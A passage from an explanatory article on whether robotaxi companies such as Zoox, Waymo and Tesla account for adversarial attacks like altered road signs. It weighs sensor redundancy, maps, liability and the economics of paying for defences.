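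Zoox (2026) says its safety case "comprehensively assesses" how these parts work together. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) describes evidence from simulation, closed courses and real roads, and notes that the framework isn't an independent certification. The article doesn't mention deliberate attacks, though Zoox may still have considered them.

Attacks would be hard to include in such a number, because the result depends on a guess about how often they happen. In the earlier invented example, with one altered sign every 100,000 miles, attacks added 5 collisions per million miles. If Zoox instead assumed one altered sign every 10 million miles, attacks would add only 0.05.

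Zoox's three million miles of driving can't show which guess is better. Even if its cars had encountered no altered signs over that distance, the true rate of encounters could plausibly be as high as one per million miles, and it could rise as soon as someone began targeting the fleet. Zoox could instead report separately how its cars behave when they encounter an altered sign, which requires no guess about attackers.

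Other companies have published different kinds of evidence:

- **Aurora and Waymo** set out their approaches to safety cases in 2021 and 2023, according to The Verge Today.
- **Motional**, another robotaxi developer, has a board that oversees cybersecurity as well as operations and product design (Motional (2026)). That could help to stop an altered sign from falling between a safety team and a security team.
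- **Baidu** has made a version of its Apollo driving software open source, so researchers can attack it without asking permission. Its robotaxis may run something quite different.
- **Qualcomm**, which supplies chips to carmakers, has published research on detecting adversarial attacks, including the test with a printed stop sign described earlier.

A company that publishes nothing about adversarial signs may still test for them regularly. It has good reason to keep the details private, since they would help an attacker, but outsiders then can't tell how careful the company is.

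### Do the companies' arguments work without a driver?

Tesla's reply to Keen Lab was weak even for driver assistance, because the dirty road patch pushed a simulated car out of its lane before an average driver could have reacted. The reply fails completely for a robotaxi. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reports that Zoox is now allowed to charge for rides in a vehicle that nobody on board could steer.

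Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, said in 2020 that attackers probably wouldn't use such tricks "until we have truly autonomous vehicles". He hoped companies would have fixed the flaws by then. Waymo now has about 4,000 such vehicles, and the published evidence doesn't show whether companies have fixed the flaws.

Sensor redundancy is a better argument because it doesn't depend on a person. Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at Cruise, told Wired that phantoms wouldn't have worked on most truly autonomous cars because they have lidar. Nassi objected that a car that ignores anything its other sensors can't confirm "will probably have some accidents". Miller answered that cars with lidar had solved that problem. The Ben-Gurion researchers hadn't tested such cars, so their results don't settle the dispute. Miller's argument also doesn't apply to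 Tesla's camera-based robotaxis, or to altered signs and traffic lights, which lidar can't read.

Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would also use crowdsourced maps. A map that gives the limit as 35 should stop a car from accelerating to 85, with or without a driver. But the map is a useful check only if the camera's mistake doesn't affect it too. If passing cars update the map from their own cameras, an altered sign that stays up long enough could change the map. The mapping software would need to flag a sudden jump from 35 to 85 as suspicious.

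Cars on sale may not make this check. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands in the United States that offer sign recognition, and they found no evidence that 12 of them use anything but the camera for it. They relied on manuals and official websites, so some of the 12 may use maps without saying so.

A company can also point out that tampering with signs is often illegal. The law probably deters most people, and it protects human drivers in the same way. It is less likely to deter an attacker who expects investigators to blame the software. Waymo's threat of legal action is narrower, because it applies only to its riders and their guests, not to strangers who tamper with signs.

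### Why a company might do too little

A company pays for only part of the harm an attack causes. A robotaxi that stops for a false obstacle may delay an ambulance, and one that misses a stop sign may hit a cyclist who does not use the service. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $200 million of harm, of which the company would pay $60 million. A defence that prevents it costs $1 million a year. On average, the defence would prevent $2 million of harm a year but save the company only $600,000, which is less than the defence costs.

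- expected saving for everyone: 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million
- expected saving for the company: 0.01 × $60 million = $0.6 million

The defence is worth its cost overall, but not to this company. These numbers are invented. A company that expected to pay for more than half of the harm would buy the defence. With driver assistance, the company may pay a smaller share because it can argue that the driver should have intervened.

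The lack of known attacks makes the 1% hard to justify in a budget. Engineers can point to thousands of ordinary perception errors and measure whether a change reduces them, but they have no confirmed attacks on public roads to count. Some defences also make the car slightly worse at reading normal signs. Tesla told Keen Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research. That is reassuring about attacks that customers or Tesla would notice, but a driver who corrects an odd swerve may never report it.

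### Liability, recalls and lost rides

Without a driver, a company loses the person it can most easily blame for a crash. If an altered sign causes a robotaxi to crash, the attacker may be unknown or unable to pay, so injured people will probably sue the operator or manufacturer. A court might still decide that the attacker's crime was the real cause, but that is harder to argue if researchers had warned the company about the weakness, as Wang and colleagues warned the maker of C2. The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because an internal report describing a weakness could become evidence against the company.

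Regulators can act after only a few incidents. In May 2024, NHTSA was investigating unexpected braking by Zoox vehicles that may have contributed to rear-end collisions, citing two reports (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024)). Nothing suggests that an attacker was involved, but a false pedestrian or sign could cause the same braking. A few successful attacks that make cars detect nonexistent objects could therefore lead to an investigation or recall, even if nobody recognised them as attacks. Attacks that hide stop signs are less likely to have this effect because they are harder to notice.

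Public distrust gives companies a strong reason to prevent a widely publicised attack, but they may also worry that discussing attacks would frighten passengers. Axios presents Zoox's publication as an attempt to build trust, and adds that even Waymo's greater openness hasn't overcome public distrust.

The cost of stopping a fleet is easier to estimate. Waymo provides about 51,000 rides a day in California. At an assumed average fare of $20, stopping all its cars there would lose about $1 million a day in fares, as much as the hypothetical defence would cost in a year. An operator that had already tested how its cars respond to altered signs might be able to keep most of them running and avoid only the affected junction, rather than park them while it ran those tests.
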